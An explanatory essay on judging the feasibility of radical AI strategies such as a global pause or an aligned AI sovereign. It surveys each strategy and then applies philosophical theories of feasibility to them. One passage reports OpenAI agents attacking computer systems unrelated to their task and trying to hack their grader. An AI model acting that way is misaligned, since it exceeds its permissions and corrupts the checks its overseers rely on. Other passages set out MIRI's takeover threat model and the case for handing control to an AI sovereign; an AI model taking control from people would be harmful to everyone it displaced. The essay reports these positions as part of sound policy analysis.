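# How to judge the feasibility of radical AI strategies such as global pauses or aligned sovereigns

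## The strategies and the charge that they are unrealistic

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have proposed several strategies for preventing one, two of them radical. One is to halt the development of more capable AI worldwide. The other is to build an AI whose goals are good for people and give it lasting authority over the world's affairs. Critics often dismiss both as unrealistic, usually without saying what would make a strategy realistic. Political philosophers study this question under the name "feasibility", which means whether, and how readily, a given agent could bring about a given outcome in given circumstances and within a given time.

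### Frontier AI, superintelligence and alignment

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these systems, and training one takes many thousands of specialised chips. A system's behaviour emerges from training instead of being written line by line, and developers have only a limited understanding of how the finished system works internally.

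Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect it soon, partly because AI systems have begun to help build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, however, President Trump gave AI in general the official name "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), so the phrase in a White House document may refer to ordinary software.

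In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) explained alignment to newspaper readers as the practice of ensuring that models' actions match human values and intentions. A misaligned system pursues something else.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has argued for longer than almost anyone that misaligned AI would be catastrophic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lays out its case, starting from the claim that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that with current methods those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, since developers can neither choose them precisely nor inspect them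 afterwards. People might then stand in the way of those goals, and the system would have more scientific and military ability than they do. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques.

Many well-informed people think the danger is lower. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said he would advise governments to assume a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, though he has also said he personally puts the risk above 50%. Others think careful developers can make the risk very small. The strategy people favour has a lot to do with how large they think the risk is.

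### Six strategies

A **global pause**, also called a halt or a moratorium, is an enforced international stop to the development of more capable AI, either temporary or open-ended. Barnett and Scher (2025), two members of MIRI's governance team who favour a halt, give the fullest description in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The halt itself could come later and might last decades, until researchers had good grounds for thinking that they could proceed safely. Barnett and Scher concede that the political will for a halt does not currently exist, so they ask governments to build the switch now and debate its use later. Researchers have since drafted a treaty for such a halt.

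An **aligned sovereign** is a superintelligence that acts on its own authority over the world's affairs and whose goals are good for people. Nick Bostrom introduced this use of "sovereign" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguished it from two more limited kinds of system, oracles and genies. An oracle only answers questions, so it could tell a health ministry how to eradicate malaria, but the ministry would still have to decide whether to follow the advice. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, so it would eradicate malaria when told to and then stop. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range objectives and needs no further orders. It might decide without asking anyone that malaria should come first, deal with it, and move on to another problem. People make the important decision once, when they set the sovereign's goals, and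 they may get no chance to correct it.

A cruder term, "handoverism", has lately replaced Bostrom's. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses it for the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the future of the species. Williams repeats one writer's guess that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Supporters tend to see it as the least bad outcome available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes the idea too, but he knows of only one alternative that he considers no worse, which is not to build superintelligence at all. For anyone who agrees with him, the two radical strategies are the only serious candidates, so it matters a great deal if one of them is impossible.

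A **coordinated slowdown** is an agreed limit on the rate of AI progress, without a halt. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave it its most detailed form in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
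3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

He was reacting in part to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei thinks that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support for slowing down, Huamani reported, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia said that each company should set its own pace. A related plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out policies for delaying superintelligence. One of its authors has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national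 security.

In a **national project to gain a lead**, one government, in most versions the American one, takes charge of AI development and races to superintelligence before its rivals. According to Barnett and Scher, who oppose the idea, its supporters expect the government to help domestic companies guard their secrets, restrict exports of AI technology, and then use AI to automate AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next. If the resulting superintelligence does what its developers intended, supporters expect the country to gain a technological or military advantage large enough to stop every competing project and perhaps impose an international regime of its own design.

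**Deterrence by threat of sabotage** also involves rival governments. Each great power threatens to disrupt, by cyberattack or other means, any AI project abroad that looks close to a decisive advantage, so that nobody gets one. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine. Security at the leading projects must be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough that foreign governments can see what is going on and interfere in time.

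Under **light regulation**, which is roughly what the United States has, private companies develop AI with limited government involvement. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of the major AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight of frontier systems. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, noted that none of it is legally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring some transparency from developers. Amodei, whose company supported those laws, now thinks transparency is not enough and wants binding rules modelled on the regulation of aircraft.

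### A map with four scenarios

Barnett and Scher present four of these strategies as scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI. They rate each scenario on four dangers: people losing control of AI, misuse by malicious or careless actors, war between great powers, and "bad lock-in", meaning a world stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
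|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt (global pause) | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch (light regulation) | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are the judgments of two people who already wanted a halt, and who present them as their own analysis rather than as measurements. Readers who think alignment is easier than MIRI does would lower several entries under loss of control. Barnett and Scher also expect the scenarios to mix in practice. For instance, a national project could turn into a negotiated halt if its leaders came to think their plan was too dangerous.

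Barnett and Scher's map leaves out the aligned sovereign and has no separate scenario for a coordinated slowdown. They wrote in May 2025, more than a year before the heads of the big companies started calling for such a slowdown. A superintelligence appears at the end of the national project, but it carries out its developers' intentions and serves a government, so it is closer to what Bostrom calls a genie. Barnett and Scher largely defer the question of what happens after a successful halt, when the world might again have to decide whether to build a sovereign.

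The table also doesn't cover feasibility. Its ratings measure how dangerous each scenario would be, so a strategy can score well even if nobody has a way to carry it out. In their lists of pros and cons, Barnett and Scher call the halt "difficult to implement" and light regulation easy to implement, because it is the default. But they also call light regulation "untenable", since they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to national security.

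### The charge

The global pause is the strategy most openly called unrealistic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and Amodei believes that developers can build it safely. The second and third are reasons not to want a pause. Only the first has much to do with whether a pause could happen, and only because it assumes that authoritarian states would carry on. Amodei calls a halt by everyone infeasible, but he apparently has no doubt that one company can halt its own work, since he adds that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to think safe development impossible.

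He had been more sweeping in January, eight months before he proposed a slowdown himself. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple, and that if the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going, with no meaningful way to enforce a deal on them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

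Others say it is too late for a pause. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs. He told her that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point", and that once it arrives he can see no future for humanity except rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He did not like the prospect. He accepted something close to the aligned sovereign because he had ruled out a pause, so if he was wrong about the pause, he no longer has that reason to accept rule by an AI.

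News reports on the September slowdown proposals are milder. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics as obstacles. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) compared a slowdown to the Cold War treaties on nuclear weapons and thought it might prove more difficult to negotiate, though governments did sign those treaties.

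PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* rejects the charge, insisting that "Pausing AI is not impossible." It argues that governments could apply pressure through the supply of chips, because very few companies can make the chips that frontier AI needs or the machines that produce them. It cites earlier agreements on dangerous technology, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the conventions against biological and chemical weapons. It also suggests that a ban in the United States alone would be enough for a time, though it assumed that China was far behind. Finally, PauseAI warns that confidently predicting failure can bring it about.

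Put the dismissals side by side and it becomes clear that the critics mean at least four different things:

- Nobody will agree. The governments that matter, above all those of the United States and China, do not want a pause, and no one has the means to change their minds.
- Nobody could check. Seismologists can detect an underground nuclear test, but a better training algorithm leaves no physical trace, and a forbidden training run may look like ordinary work in a data centre.
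- Joining would be irrational. Each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, according to a familiar argument from game theory, so even a government that fears AI should refuse.
- It is too late. The knowledge, the chips and the momentum already exist.

Different facts would refute each of these objections. A reliable way of monitoring chips would answer the objection about checking but not the one about lateness. A treaty between the United States and China would refute the first objection and make the second urgent.

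These four complaints often come with another, that a pause would do harm. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats this separately from feasibility. It says that efforts at restraint face significant barriers even where the political will is serious, and that they can also backfire by concentrating power or unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes. Supporters of restraint can confuse the two questions as well. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule next to the harm from regulating it too little. She may well be right, but it wouldn't follow that anyone is able to stop AI.

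Someone who calls a global pause infeasible, without implying anything about whether it would be good, might mean that no one could bring it about, whatever they did, or only that an attempt would probably fail. A pause could also be infeasible for a single campaigner but feasible for the presidents of the United States and China acting together.

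## What a feasibility claim says, and about whom

The claim "a global pause is infeasible" is too incomplete to check. A complete feasibility claim has the form "agent A can bring about outcome O in circumstances C within time T." The short claim gives only the outcome, and gives it loosely, since a one-year halt and an open-ended one are both global pauses. It omits who would do the halting, whether the deadline is next year or 2040, and whether the circumstances include today's leaders and inspection methods. Two people can disagree about the short claim even if they agree on every complete version of it.

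### From "it can be brought about" to a complete claim

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, builds up the complete claim in steps. She starts from the common idea that an outcome is feasible if "it can be brought about". The passive verb leaves out who would do this, so her next version requires that some agent exists who can bring the outcome about. She then defines "can" to mean that the agent has an available action with a greater than zero chance of producing the outcome.

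Her example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. If a fruit-pickers' union is working nearby and has nothing else to do, it can pick all the grapes in time, so a full harvest is feasible. A single picker will fail however hard she works. (Someone very cautious about probabilities might refuse to put the picker's chance at exactly zero, which is one reason to want degrees of feasibility as well as a yes or no.) If the nearest team able to do the job is several countries away, the harvest is still feasible, because the team could fly in, as neurosurgeons sometimes do. Flying them in would probably cost more than the grapes are worth, which is a reason not to do it but doesn't make the harvest infeasible.

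Some philosophers define the feasible as whatever an agent can achieve without undue cost. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, replies that whether a proposal is feasible and whether it would be extremely costly seem to be different questions. On his view, a critic who says that a pause would deprive the world of too many new medicines has given a reason against a pause, but hasn't said whether anyone could arrange one.

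Unlike the grapes example, most political proposals don't come with a deadline, so Lawford-Smith's final version adds a period of time within which some agent must have a suitable action available. She imagines citizens who have not registered to vote. They can't vote today, but registering takes one online form, so it would be odd to call their voting infeasible if the election is next month.

Her final version still requires only that some agent can bring the outcome about. Suppose Stephanie can make Jonathan run ten kilometres by threatening to put dairy products in his vegan meals. Then it is feasible *that* Jonathan runs ten kilometres, but whether it is feasible *for* Jonathan depends on what he can do. Similarly, it may be feasible that an AI company shuts down a project because a government can order it to, even if the company's directors could never bring themselves to decide on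 it.

For practical purposes, what is "feasible for" a particular agent usually matters more. Lawford-Smith compares two agents who might help North Koreans to emigrate. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving, since he only has to choose to do so. It isn't very feasible for Australia to take the emigrants in, since Kim would have to let them out first. Kim's unwillingness limits what Australia can do, but not what he can do himself. Lawford-Smith adds that anyone without influence over Kim would be foolish to rely on him to lift the restrictions.

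### Which groups can act

The fruit-pickers' union counts as an agent because it can decide as a group and coordinate its members. A crowd of pickers who happen to live near the vineyard can do neither. If one of them is keen but the rest refuse, nobody can get the grapes picked.

In *The Tripartite Model*, Collins (2019) sorts groups more finely, into collectives, coalitions and combinations. A collective has a procedure for making decisions and for giving its members roles in carrying them out. The United Kingdom is one, with its parliament, ministries and courts. The members of a coalition share a goal and tend to work together towards it, but have no such procedure. Her example is conservatives in Britain and America who want to defend liberal democracy. Every other group is a combination, including the "international community", which Ban Ki-moon once said had a duty to stop the bloodshed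 in Syria. On her account, only collectives can have duties of their own. The requirements for being a collective are fairly easy to meet, since a dictatorship can be one, and so can a group that acts only when all its members agree.

An action can be infeasible for a group even if it would succeed if every member tried, because the group may have no way to decide on it together. Many philosophers say that an action is feasible if the agent would probably succeed on trying. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, applies this definition to everyone on Earth touching their own nose next Tuesday. If everybody able to do it tried, they would succeed, so the definition makes it highly feasible, more so than a football team scoring from a planned move. The same reasoning would recommend universal kindness over reform of UN peacekeeping as a route to world peace. But billions of people have no way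 to jointly decide to touch their noses, and most would never learn that they were being asked to.

She also describes two people in separate rooms, each with a row of 1,000 numbered buttons. If they both press the same number, they will save a stranger's life, but they can't communicate. Pressing a button is easy, and they might match by luck, but saving the stranger isn't feasible for them. It would be feasible if they had a telephone line.

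Southwood thinks that restricting feasibility to agents has drawbacks. It makes every claim about what an unorganised group can do false, or neither true nor false, yet many of the most important questions in politics are about whether an unorganised group could become organised. Rewriting such claims as claims about individuals doesn't fully solve the problem, because each member may be able to do her part even if the members can't work together. Some institutions may also arise without anyone bringing them about. Southwood suggests, for example, that the only realistic prospect of democracy in Equatorial Guinea might be a gradual evolution of institutions.

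These are fair objections to a general theory, but they matter less for a global pause, which needs someone to enforce it. If no existing agent could enforce a pause, we can still ask whether existing agents could create an agent able to do so. Lawford-Smith allows for this by counting forming a collective as an action that agents can sometimes take, provided that at least one other agent is willing.

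### Deciding, acting and getting the result

*Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert 2017) separates three points at which an agent can fail: deciding to act, acting, and achieving the desired result. Its main example is a strike for higher pay. The workers have to decide to strike, start the strike and keep it going, and get concessions from the managers. Maria may find it hard to join because she tends to let others take the risks, while John may join readily but turn out to be hopeless at bargaining. A union planning the strike needs to know about both of them because they need different kinds of help.

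An agent may have trouble deciding to act, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose a spider is about to attack Pedro's helpless friend. Pedro could easily brush it aside if he decided to, but he has a phobia that may leave him unable to decide, so he might do better to call someone else. This is why Gilabert's definition requires both that the agent would succeed if they tried and that they are able to try.

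A government that wanted a pause could fail at any of these points. Its ministers might be too divided to agree on one. They might agree but lack the legal powers or the inspectors to close a data centre. Or they might close every data centre in the country while the work continued abroad. Common objections to a pause also concern different points. "Nobody will agree" and "joining would be irrational" are doubts about deciding. "Nobody could check" is mostly a doubt about the result, because governments could sign and announce a halt that secret projects then ignored.

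### Which facts to hold fixed

A feasibility claim can name its agent, outcome and deadline and still be ambiguous, because "circumstances" can cover many different facts. On what philosophers call a multivocal account, "feasible" has many precise meanings, each holding a different set of facts fixed. In each of these meanings, an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent could bring it about by intentional action while those facts stayed as they are. The success must also owe something to the agent's competence and not depend on freak luck, which excludes a person with no medical training who happens to make exactly the right movements for brain surgery. Many political reforms are feasible if only the laws of physics are held fixed, but far fewer are if every voter's present opinions are held fixed too. So it is sensible to ask anyone who calls a reform infeasible which facts they are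 holding fixed.

Which facts to hold fixed depends on the decision at hand. A diplomat preparing for talks next month should hold fixed who governs China and what inspectors can currently detect. A foundation deciding whether to fund ten years of work on better inspection methods should not treat detection as fixed, since the money is meant to improve it. When Amodei called a halt "fundamentally untenable", he held fixed the resolve of authoritarian governments and the lack of enforcement. His conclusion may well follow from those two facts, but it gives the foundation very little guidance.

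A weakness of the multivocal account is that it has no general rule for choosing the facts, so anyone who wants a particular verdict can pick the facts that deliver it. The best protection is probably to make people say which facts they picked.

Zuolo (2024), in *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account*, thinks the choice of viewpoint matters too. Philosophers agree that judgments of feasibility should guide action, he argues, yet the two most important accounts describe constraints as an outside observer would. He describes them from the standpoint of the agent who has to act, and finds four kinds:

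- Barriers are things that the laws of nature make impossible.
- Limitations are limits on resources.
- Boundaries are limits on the agent's own abilities.
- Rubber Walls are other people's unwillingness.

To an observer, a shortage of inspectors and a hostile foreign government may both just be facts that make a pause less likely, but a government trying to arrange a pause would have to treat them differently. It can recruit inspectors, but it has to persuade, pay or threaten the other government, which may push back. The standpoint also matters because a president's refusal to negotiate is a Rubber Wall for a campaigner but a choice for the president.

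### What the judgment is for

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood argues that the basic function of feasibility judgments is to settle which actions are worth deliberating about. He compares an agent's options to a state's legal jurisdiction. Australia can require people who drive mopeds in Australia to hold a licence, and Australians can argue about whether it should. But a law making skateboarders in New Zealand wear helmets would be invalid, however sensible, because Australia has no power to make it. Southwood thinks infeasible actions lie outside an agent's jurisdiction as a deliberator in much the same way. No law of nature stops Tuvalu from resolving the Israel-Palestine conflict single-handedly, but its government would be mistaken to deliberate about whether to do so.

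A more familiar view is that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. Southwood finds this inadequate because it doesn't explain why deliberating about infeasible things seems inappropriate. Plenty of things that nobody has a duty to do are still worth deliberating about, such as giving all one's money to Oxfam.

His account also suggests that mistaken judgments of infeasibility are especially likely to last, because people stop deliberating about actions they consider infeasible. A government that has dismissed a global pause as infeasible is unlikely to commission a study that might change its mind.

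Carey (2025) argues in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that this is only one use of feasibility judgments. Once the options have been identified, these judgments also help people choose between a likely success and a long shot. People also use them to predict what will happen, to compare a proposal with something similar that has worked elsewhere, and to decide whom to blame.

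These uses require different facts. Carey imagines campaigners against the death penalty who have good reason to think that most voters will be persuaded by figures on what executions cost but not by appeals to human dignity. The campaigners would be irresponsible to ignore this when planning. But the voters could still vote on the better ground of human dignity, and Carey thinks one may blame them if they don't. So it is consistent to say that voting for the right reason is feasible for the voters but that getting them to do it isn't feasible for the campaigners.

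The sharpest disagreement is about blame. Southwood points out that we often criticise people for failing to do what was infeasible at the time, for instance when they had made it infeasible themselves. Carey replies that we blame them because acting properly was feasible at some earlier point. His reply seems right. A government that refused for years to develop any way to monitor chips, for example, could not later excuse itself by saying that a monitored halt had become infeasible.

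Southwood can accept that feasibility claims have these other uses, as long as they are also fit to settle what is worth deliberating about, so the dispute is partly over which use should be called feasibility. Carey's longer list is more helpful for arguments about AI, because people in those arguments make feasibility claims for different purposes. PauseAI makes a comparison when it cites the Montreal Protocol. Someone who says that Washington and Beijing will never sign an agreement to pause is making a prediction, which could be correct even if a pause is worth the two governments' consideration.

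### One claim about five agents

The feasibility of having an enforced international halt in force by the end of 2028, starting from the circumstances of December 2026, depends heavily on whose options are being considered.

PauseAI, a campaign group, is an agent because it can decide things as an organisation, and it has already decided and begun to act. Its difficulty is getting results, because publishing, protesting and lobbying can stop a training run only by changing the minds of people who have power over companies or chips. Its chance of bringing about a halt in two years isn't zero, but "infeasible" is a reasonable rough description. Getting a few more legislators to support a pause in public is much more feasible for it.

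Anthropic can stop its own work, as Amodei accepts, though its directors might find it hard to stick to that decision while competitors pulled ahead. But a global pause requires every AI company to stop. Anthropic could also press governments for a halt, and they would probably listen to it more than to PauseAI. A pause is therefore somewhat more feasible for Anthropic than for the campaigners, but it still depends almost entirely on other people.

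The US president can open talks with Beijing, direct federal agencies and ask Congress for new powers. He can't bind China, so a pause is far from certain even if he does everything in his power to get one. His own reluctance is among the largest obstacles facing PauseAI, but it doesn't limit what he can do. A forecaster would be right to count that reluctance when predicting whether a pause will happen, but the president can't cite it as proof that a pause is infeasible for him. If he never tried and AI later caused a disaster, people would have grounds to blame him.

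**The United States and China together.** Each country is a collective, but the two have no shared procedure for deciding to halt AI, so strictly speaking the pair isn't yet an agent. A joint commission in which each side held a veto might be enough to make it one, given how little Collins requires. Such a body would have better options than any other agent considered here, because the two governments could act against developers at home and put pressure on other countries. The claim that a pause is infeasible "for the US and China" therefore conflates two claims. One is that a joint body would fail to stop AI development even if it existed. The other is that neither government can get the other to help create it. Critics who say that nobody will agree mean the second. The evidence for that claim is mainly what the two governments currently want, which has little bearing on the first.

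**Humanity.** AI development would stop if everyone stopped building more capable AI, but humanity has no procedure for deciding to do that. Taken literally, then, neither "humanity can pause AI" nor "humanity can't pause AI" describes the abilities of any agent. Collins suggests a charitable reading. When people say that an unorganised group has a duty, they can mean that each member should act in response to the others, with a view to the shared goal. For a pause, that might mean each government offering to join a halt if the others do.

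People discussing AI often say "we" without specifying whom they mean. The lab employee in Teslo's essay, for instance, said that "we" cannot stop superintelligence now. If he meant his own company's work, he was wrong, since a company can stop its own work. If he meant humanity, he was referring to something that can't make decisions. If he meant the American and Chinese governments, his claim was serious, but it needs evidence about what those two governments could do.

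## Hard constraints, soft constraints and degrees of feasibility

Suppose the lab employee who told Teslo that "we cannot stop" superintelligence was thinking of the American and Chinese governments. He may have meant that nothing they could do has any chance of working, in which case one plan with a slim chance of success would prove him wrong. Or he may have meant only that whatever they tried would probably fail, and disproving that would take evidence about the odds.

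### Two tests and two formulas

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, proposed a binary and a scalar test of feasibility, and much of the later debate starts from them. Under the binary test, an outcome is feasible for an agent only if no hard constraint rules out the agent's bringing it about. A hard constraint is a fact that nobody can get round, such as a law of nature. The scalar test compares how likely agents would be to succeed if they tried. For example, closing one country's data centres is more feasible for its president than getting a treaty signed is for a campaign group if the president would be more likely to succeed. That likelihood depends on soft constraints, which are obstacles that people can change, such as a hostile public or an awkward voting rule.

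Lawford-Smith put both ideas into symbols. An outcome O is binary-feasible (BF) on this condition:

BF(O) if and only if ∃A such that P(O | A) > 0

The sign ∃ means "there exists", A is an action that some agent has available, and P(O | A) is the probability of O given that the agent takes that action. In words, somebody could do something that has some chance of producing O, as in the vineyard example. Scalar feasibility (SF) is a number from 0 to 1:

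SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here max A is the available action that gives O its highest probability. For example, how feasible it is for someone to break a window depends on what would happen if she threw a brick at it, not on what would happen if she only stared at it. When we judge how feasible an outcome is *for* a particular agent, we count only that agent's actions.

Lawford-Smith made the binary test lenient on purpose because she thinks we shouldn't rule out a very good outcome unless we are fairly sure that nobody can reach it. Nearly every serious political proposal therefore passes, so the test seldom settles an argument. A one-year global halt passes, for example, because no law of logic or nature prevents governments from closing data centres. This is why she thinks scalar feasibility matters more in politics. An outcome with a low score can still be worth pursuing if it would be good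 enough, unless the score is zero.

Hamlin (2017) remarks in *Feasibility Four Ways* that this approach shifts much of the difficulty to other questions: which constraints are hard, which are soft, and what it means for an agent to try.

### Hard constraints

Some hard constraints are timeless. Lawford-Smith mentions a theory that requires every citizen to have more than the average national income, which is a contradiction. A global halt during which one country kept developing more capable AI would also be a contradiction, so diplomacy could never achieve it.

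Other hard constraints are time-sensitive, meaning that they make something impossible now but perhaps not later. For example, a builder cannot use more money or workers than they could obtain by any means. Similarly, if a treaty required 5,000 trained inspectors next month and only 500 people in the world had the skills, it would be infeasible next month, but a few years of training might make it feasible.

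A hard constraint can also apply to everyone or only to some agents. A person who speaks only English cannot hold a conversation in Portuguese today, but millions of other people can, and she could learn. A person with incurable paraplegia cannot walk, though most people can, and that limit is permanent. Similarly, a campaign group has no legal power to close a data centre, but a government may.

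Political proposals rarely break constraints that hold for everyone at all times. They more often break constraints that change over time or apply only to particular agents, because the people proposing them lack information about resources or about the agent. Lawford-Smith's example is a plan to make the Sahara fertile with artificial rain clouds. Its feasibility depends on the technology's capabilities and cost.

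People can easily mistake a limit on present knowledge for a limit set by nature. Hamlin points out that space flight was infeasible in the early twentieth century relative to what people then knew, although the laws of physics always allowed it. Someone who says in 2026 that inspectors could never detect a secret training run may be making the same mistake. But they may turn out to be right, because some technologies are never developed.

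### Soft constraints

Lawford-Smith lists economic, institutional and cultural soft constraints, and adds the motivation and psychology of other people. All of them bear on a global pause:

- **Economic.** Companies have spent heavily on chips and data centres, and their investors expect a return.
- **Institutional.** An American president needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.
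- **Cultural.** Many people admire technical progress and distrust governments that restrict it.
- **Other people's motivation.** The Chinese government may not want a halt, which makes one harder for Washington to bring about, and the reverse is equally true.

None of these facts makes a pause impossible. Lawford-Smith gives the example of socialist reform in a capitalist country, where the existing economy and the people who support it make success less likely but not impossible. Reformers can also weaken soft constraints over time. When a reform clashes with deep religious beliefs, for example, she would prefer years of better science education to sudden coercion.

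She does not count effort as a constraint of any kind. In her example, Brett could try to save his marriage by staging his wife's favourite opera. This would take all his time and money, but he has both, so staging the opera is feasible for him, and the only remaining question is how likely it is to work. Putting all one's money on black at a casino takes almost no effort, but it is a poor way to double the money because the odds favour the house. Similarly, an AI company might find it agonising to halt its research even though doing so is entirely feasible, while signing a petition is painless but very unlikely to stop anything.

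### When "cannot" means "will not"

Some actions are easy but very unlikely, and Carey notes that philosophers often treat such cases as decisive against equating feasibility with plain probability. The political philosopher David Estlund's example in *Democratic Authority* (2008) is dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which you could easily do but almost certainly never will. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, and he is unlikely to be there only because he is unlikely to try.

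Both of Lawford-Smith's formulas handle these cases correctly. P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome *given* that the agent acts, so other people's reluctance lowers it, as Kim Jong-un's does for Australia, but the agent's own reluctance never does.

Her stated reason for treating the two differently is that she doesn't want to let agents "off the moral hook". Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends most of her account but rejects this reason, because her account also makes feasibility independent of desirability, so what counts as a constraint can't depend on whom we want to blame. Silva gets the same result from a theory of ability, on which people are able to do something if they would do it when they tried. Unwillingness then doesn't count as a constraint, and no appeal to morality is needed, which seems a better foundation.

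The theory has trouble with people who cannot even try, like Pedro with his spider phobia. Silva thinks such cases matter little in politics. He says most heroin addicts can find the motivation to quit without clinical help, so a voter can surely try not to vote for a racist.

An AI company that says it "cannot" stop is usually unwilling to stop, not unable. Its directors could try to cancel the next training run, and they would very probably succeed. They may mean that stopping would ruin the company, which is a cost. They may mean that competitors would carry on, so the world would be no safer. That could well be true, but it concerns a global halt rather than a halt to the company's own work. Or they may mean that the shareholders would replace them. This is a real soft constraint on the directors, because shareholders are other people, but it shows only that the company's owners would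 choose to go on, not that the company is unable to stop.

Governments also use "cannot" to describe choices. A government that says it cannot join a halt while its rivals refuse has decided not to join. That decision may be wise, but the government owes its citizens an argument that falling behind would be worse than the danger from AI. By contrast, a president whose legislature has denied him the power to close data centres faces an institutional constraint, though it would not apply if he and the legislature acted together.

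Stemplowska distinguishes unwillingness from inability by how an agent would respond to incentives. An agent is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get her to try, even one that nobody could offer, such as immortality or eternal beauty. An action is feasible for her if she would probably perform it given such an incentive. Someone who refuses to go near spiders but would do so for her child's happiness is therefore able to do it. But a person who has gone without sleep for long enough can't will herself to stay awake, whatever incentive she is offered.

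She adds two qualifications. First, if an agent refuses only because they think an action is wrong, we should ask what they would do if they didn't think so. Otherwise murder would count as infeasible for most people, since they would not commit it for any reward, and that would be an odd thing to say. Second, the agent must know how to perform the action, or be in a position to find out, without learning it from the offer itself. A prisoner who has no idea that pressing a certain stone opens a secret passage cannot escape that way, even though pressing the stone is easy.

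In *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), Stemplowska argues that Estlund's account counts too many actions as feasible. On his account, an action is feasible if the agent would tend to succeed on trying. For AI companies, however, the two accounts agree. A company that would stop for a trillion dollars is able to stop without being paid. A company that refuses because it believes stopping would be wrong, for instance because an authoritarian state would then take the lead, is also able to stop. The right response to its moral objection is to find out whether the objection is sound.

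### A frontier set by everything we have

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, prefers a single test and puts the agent's own motivation back among the constraints. He adapts the production possibility frontier from economics, which is the outer limit of what a country can produce with fixed resources. A country with fixed amounts of steel, labour and know-how can build many bridges or many ships, but only some combinations of the two. Wiens extends the idea to everything that people use to change society, including money, technology, institutions and political will. He counts an outcome as feasible only if people could realise it with resources that they have or could acquire.

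Wiens distinguishes acquiring resources from using them. People can convert some of one resource into another, for instance by using schools and public institutions to make citizens more willing to cooperate, but only within limits. They then use the resulting stock to bring about the outcome, which requires all the ingredients at once. Wiens imagines a goal that takes 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 units of motivation, 5 units of technology and $15 million. A society might be able to raise enough of any one of these but not all four together, because getting one uses up what it needs for the others. A global halt could fail in this way if leaders used up so much goodwill creating an inspection agency that they had too little left to get a treaty ratified.

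Wiens counts motivation as a resource, but he excludes only the options that people are incapable of bringing themselves to choose. On his account, a company's mere preference for racing doesn't make stopping infeasible. He also claims only to have found a necessary condition for feasibility. Southwood shows that it isn't sufficient, because winning ten lotteries in one day is consistent with a person's resources but would be a fluke.

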